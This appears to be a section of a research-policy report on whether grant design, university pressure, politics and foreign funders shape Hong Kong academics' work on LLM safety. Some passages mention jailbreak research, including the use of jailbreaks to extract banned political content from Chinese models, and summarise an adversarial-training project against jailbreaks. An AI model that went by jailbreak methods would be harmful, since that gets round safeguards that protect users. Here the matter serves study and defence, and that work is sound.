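Most Hong Kong awards to individuals do not name a topic, so their size and length may matter more. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at the largest US research universities how a hypothetical grant of random size and duration would change their work. Realistic differences of 15% to 30% in grant design shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The RGC's 13% cut in the average GRF award since 2024/25 is just below that range, so it has probably not changed many professors' choice of subject.

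In the survey, longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Professors offered smaller grants were more likely to say they would try projects less related to their current work, while those offered larger ones leaned towards expanding their current work. A GRF award may therefore be a reasonable size for trying out a new subject such as safety. The professors were responding to a thought experiment, though, and those with students to pay may act more cautiously than they say.

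The closest evidence on AI comes from the mainland. *Exploring the subject heterogeneity of scientific research projects funding* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) analysed the NSFC's AI grants from 2009 to 2018. Funding did not significantly change how keenly scholars pursued popular topics, and it did more to develop scholars than to advance new topics, especially in the short term. Funding more people improved research performance more than giving larger sums. The study period ends before Hong Kong universities could apply and before chatbots became a common subject, but the grants paid for the same things that a Hong Kong AI group buys today.

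The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* describes interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, who often changed course between winning a grant and publishing. Chance discoveries, failures and curiosity all played a part. AI experiments take less time than most biomedical ones, so an AI group can probably move further from its original plan during a three-year grant. A grant for federated learning can therefore lead to safety papers, and a grant for safety could just as easily lead to papers on something else.

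### The pressure to apply

Grants can also affect research because universities press professors to keep applying for them. In a July 2020 email (HKUST, *GRF/ECS*, 2020), an associate dean at HKUST's humanities and social science school told staff that the school expected everyone eligible to apply for a GRF or ECS award, even those who had won one in the past year or two. The associate dean added that a new system for research students made it "even more imperative" to write them into grants. To count as "research active" under the school's policy, staff had to have applied for an outside grant within the past three years in social science, or five in humanities.

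Carsten Holz, an economist at the school, objected that such requirements narrowed the scope for research and that one could win a Nobel Prize in economics without holding a grant. The email lets applicants choose their topic and comes from a school with no computer scientists. The point about students is most likely to apply to an AI group, because a professor who needs a grant to take on a student has a reason to propose whatever seems most likely to win funding.

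Pressure on the mainland is at least as strong. *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding*, a brief from Stanford University's research centre SCCEI, says that scholars need an NSFC grant for tenure, while the number of science and engineering doctorates is growing nearly three times as fast as the number of newly funded researchers. This matters to young staff at Hong Kong universities' Shenzhen institutes who hope to move to mainland universities. Research Professional News' *Analysis of increased grant sizes suggests improved internationalisation but underlying problems* reported on a study in which rising Chinese government funding appeared to increase the number of papers but not their quality.

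The UGC commissioned RAND's *Review of the Research Grants Council in Hong Kong*, which drew on surveys and interviews with researchers, panel members and others. Many praised what the RGC had achieved, but many found the application process too burdensome, and respondents disagreed about whether awards were the right size and length. They did not understand the RGC's overall aims well. The published summary does not cover whether researchers changed their topics to win grants.

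The funder's standing matters as well as the size of the grant. In an older dispute, the government's Central Policy Unit took over a HK$20 million-a-year policy research scheme from the RGC. Roland Chin, then provost of HKU and a former RGC chairman, said the money "would not count" in scholars' appraisals, according to the South China Morning Post's *Scholars may shun CPU research funds amid politicisation suspicions*. If AIRDI offers grants for LLM safety, young professors may hesitate to apply until their universities decide how to treat the grants in appraisals.

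### Politics, mainland money and what legislators want

When President Xi opened national funding to Hong Kong in 2018, two senior academics rejected the idea that it would bring orders from Beijing, Peace Chiu reported in *Scientists in Hong Kong will not bend to Beijing*. Andy Hor, HKU's vice-president for research, said that academics valued their reputations too much to feel obliged to follow such orders. Joseph Lee, an engineering professor at HKUST, said that independent experts approved national projects. Both had reason to welcome the money, and their answers dealt with direct orders, not the topics funders set in their calls.

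Human Rights Watch interviewed 25 academics at the eight publicly funded universities between 2022 and 2024 for *We Can't Write the Truth Anymore* (2024). Some said that GRF applicants tended to avoid politically sensitive subjects. One, from HKBU, said that grants weighed heavily in contract renewal, tenure and promotion, and that people feared proposals on such subjects would fail. Another had stopped applying, and a third doubted that anyone would now propose to study the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Others reported no trouble getting funding, and several said the process was too opaque to tell whether politics had affected a decision.

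Some academics did propose research on sensitive subjects. Holz (2020) asked the RGC for HK$188,000 to study academic freedom at HKUST, including a survey of its staff.

The examples about grants that academics gave Human Rights Watch come from politics and history. A few interviewees, including some in the physical sciences, felt little or no pressure, and the same is probably true of most people working on LLM safety. The most likely exception is research that tests how Chinese models handle political questions or uses jailbreaks to get banned political content out of them. A professor could easily choose weapons or fraud as the test case instead, and nobody reading the proposal would know that politics had affected the choice.

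Legislators' requests on AI safety have mainly been for rules. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's June 2026 brief records members' concern about AI agents with badly set permissions and their suggestions for security guidelines and a law on AI-generated content. Members also asked for more computing power and for AIRDI to divide work among research bodies. The brief records no requests for safety research grants.

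Duncan Chiu, the legislator for the technology sector, became chairman of the RAISe+ steering committee when the scheme began. He hoped its projects would "do good in the world and benefit the economy", according to the South China Morning Post's *Head of steering committee for HK$10 billion fund for university research teams*. The assessors consider whether a project is commercially viable and whether it either is relevant to government policy or benefits the community. A safety project could show community benefit more easily than commercial viability.

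### Funders who name LLM safety

In April 2025 Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, opened its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025*, a kind of call that Hong Kong's funders have not offered. It has four themes: discrimination, copyright, social resilience and "Control of Agents". The first of the three sub-themes under "Control of Agents" is "Alignment and safety". A project can receive up to S$1.2 million (about HK$7 million) over three years, more than eight times the average GRF award. Up to S$900,000 goes to the technical experts and up to S$300,000 to partners in the social sciences, humanities or arts. Applications closed in July, and projects were due to start in January 2026, a shorter wait than for the GRF.

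The programme supports institutions based in Singapore, so a Hong Kong university could not win the grant, though a Hong Kong professor might still work with a winning team. The call is too recent to show whether it has drawn people into the subject. A team could choose the agent theme without studying alignment, by working on the sub-themes of communication or evaluation.

Private foundations can be more specific. Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder, awarded US$371,000 (about HK$2.9 million) to Lin Li and Yarin Gal, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*. They are working on adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. Their version attacks the model by altering its internal representations of text, but only to states that a real prompt could produce. They aim to make a model resist unfamiliar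 jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests.

The grant runs for 17 months, from March 2026 to July 2027, and pays for staff, computing, evaluation and conferences. It provides more than seven times as much per month as an average GRF award spread over three years, enough for a group to hire an experienced researcher and rent processors at the same time. But Li had studied adversarial training since completing a doctorate, and a third member of the team, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had done pioneering work on this form of adversarial training. The money let specialists continue their work, which is consistent with Myers's results.

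Hong Kong groups can apply to at least some of these programmes. Coefficient Giving said of its call on AI governance that "Anyone is eligible to apply", and its *Request for Proposals*, a listing of the same call with a January 2026 deadline, welcomed applicants worldwide. The call covered technical work such as model evaluations, so a group that measures jailbreaks could have made a case for funding. No Hong Kong university appears to have won one of its AI safety awards, though there may be one that was not publicised.

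American foundations fund Hong Kong universities in other fields, so location alone does not rule out a grant. The Gates Foundation's *The University of Hong Kong* (2025) records US$600,000 for research on health and development policy, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology* records US$300,000 for research on cutting carbon emissions from shipping. Politics might still discourage some applicants. Human Rights Watch describes a project that left a Hong Kong university around 2017 after a senior manager raised concerns about its foreign funders and called the project "anti-China". A technical study of jailbreaks is much less likely to draw that accusation.

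### Five explanations for Hong Kong's safety papers

Hong Kong groups publish on LLM safety even though their funders rarely name it. Five explanations are plausible, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Public funding | Groups publish more on safety after an award than similar groups whose proposals failed, and less once the money ends |
| Supervisors' earlier work | Most safety authors published on robustness, privacy or security first, and began on LLMs whatever grants they held |
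| Conference demand | Safety papers increase at about the same time in cities with very different funders, and follow whatever conferences favour |
| Company partners | Safety papers cluster in groups with company money and deal with problems that companies have |
| Low cost | Small groups do a large share of the work, mostly by testing existing models or retraining small ones |

The best direct evidence is for the influence of supervisors' earlier work. Han's jailbreak work began before the YCRG, and several papers credit grants that predate ChatGPT. But this influence is hard to separate from that of public funding. A professor with a background in security is more likely both to win a grant and to write about jailbreaks, so grants and jailbreak papers would go together even if the grants had no effect.

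Company partners probably explain some privacy work, such as PolyU's projects with Huawei, and could also narrow the questions a group studies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. It describes how tobacco firms favoured research that shifted blame for illness away from smoking, and argues that scientists who needed grants had reason to adjust their questions. A company that sells chatbots has a similar but weaker interest. If company money were the main influence on what researchers study, Hong Kong would produce many papers on protecting customers' data and few on weaknesses in the sponsors' own models.

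Low cost explains how a small group can afford safety research, but not why it would choose safety, since many other LLM topics are just as cheap, including prompting a model to do a new task. Conference demand could be the reason, and comparing Hong Kong with Singapore could help separate its effect from that of funding. If safety papers grow at similar rates in both cities from 2026, the Singapore funding call probably made little difference. Faster growth in Singapore would be some evidence that funding matters, although the two cities differ in many other ways.

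The RGC has the records needed for a better test. It could compare funded and rejected computing proposals with nearly equal ratings by counting the safety papers each applicant published over the next three years. If, for example, 5% of the rejected applicants and 10% of the funded ones went on to publish on safety, a study would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The RGC made only 1,277 GRF awards across all subjects in 2026/27, so it would have to pool several rounds of computing proposals, and hardly any rounds from before 2023 would be useful.
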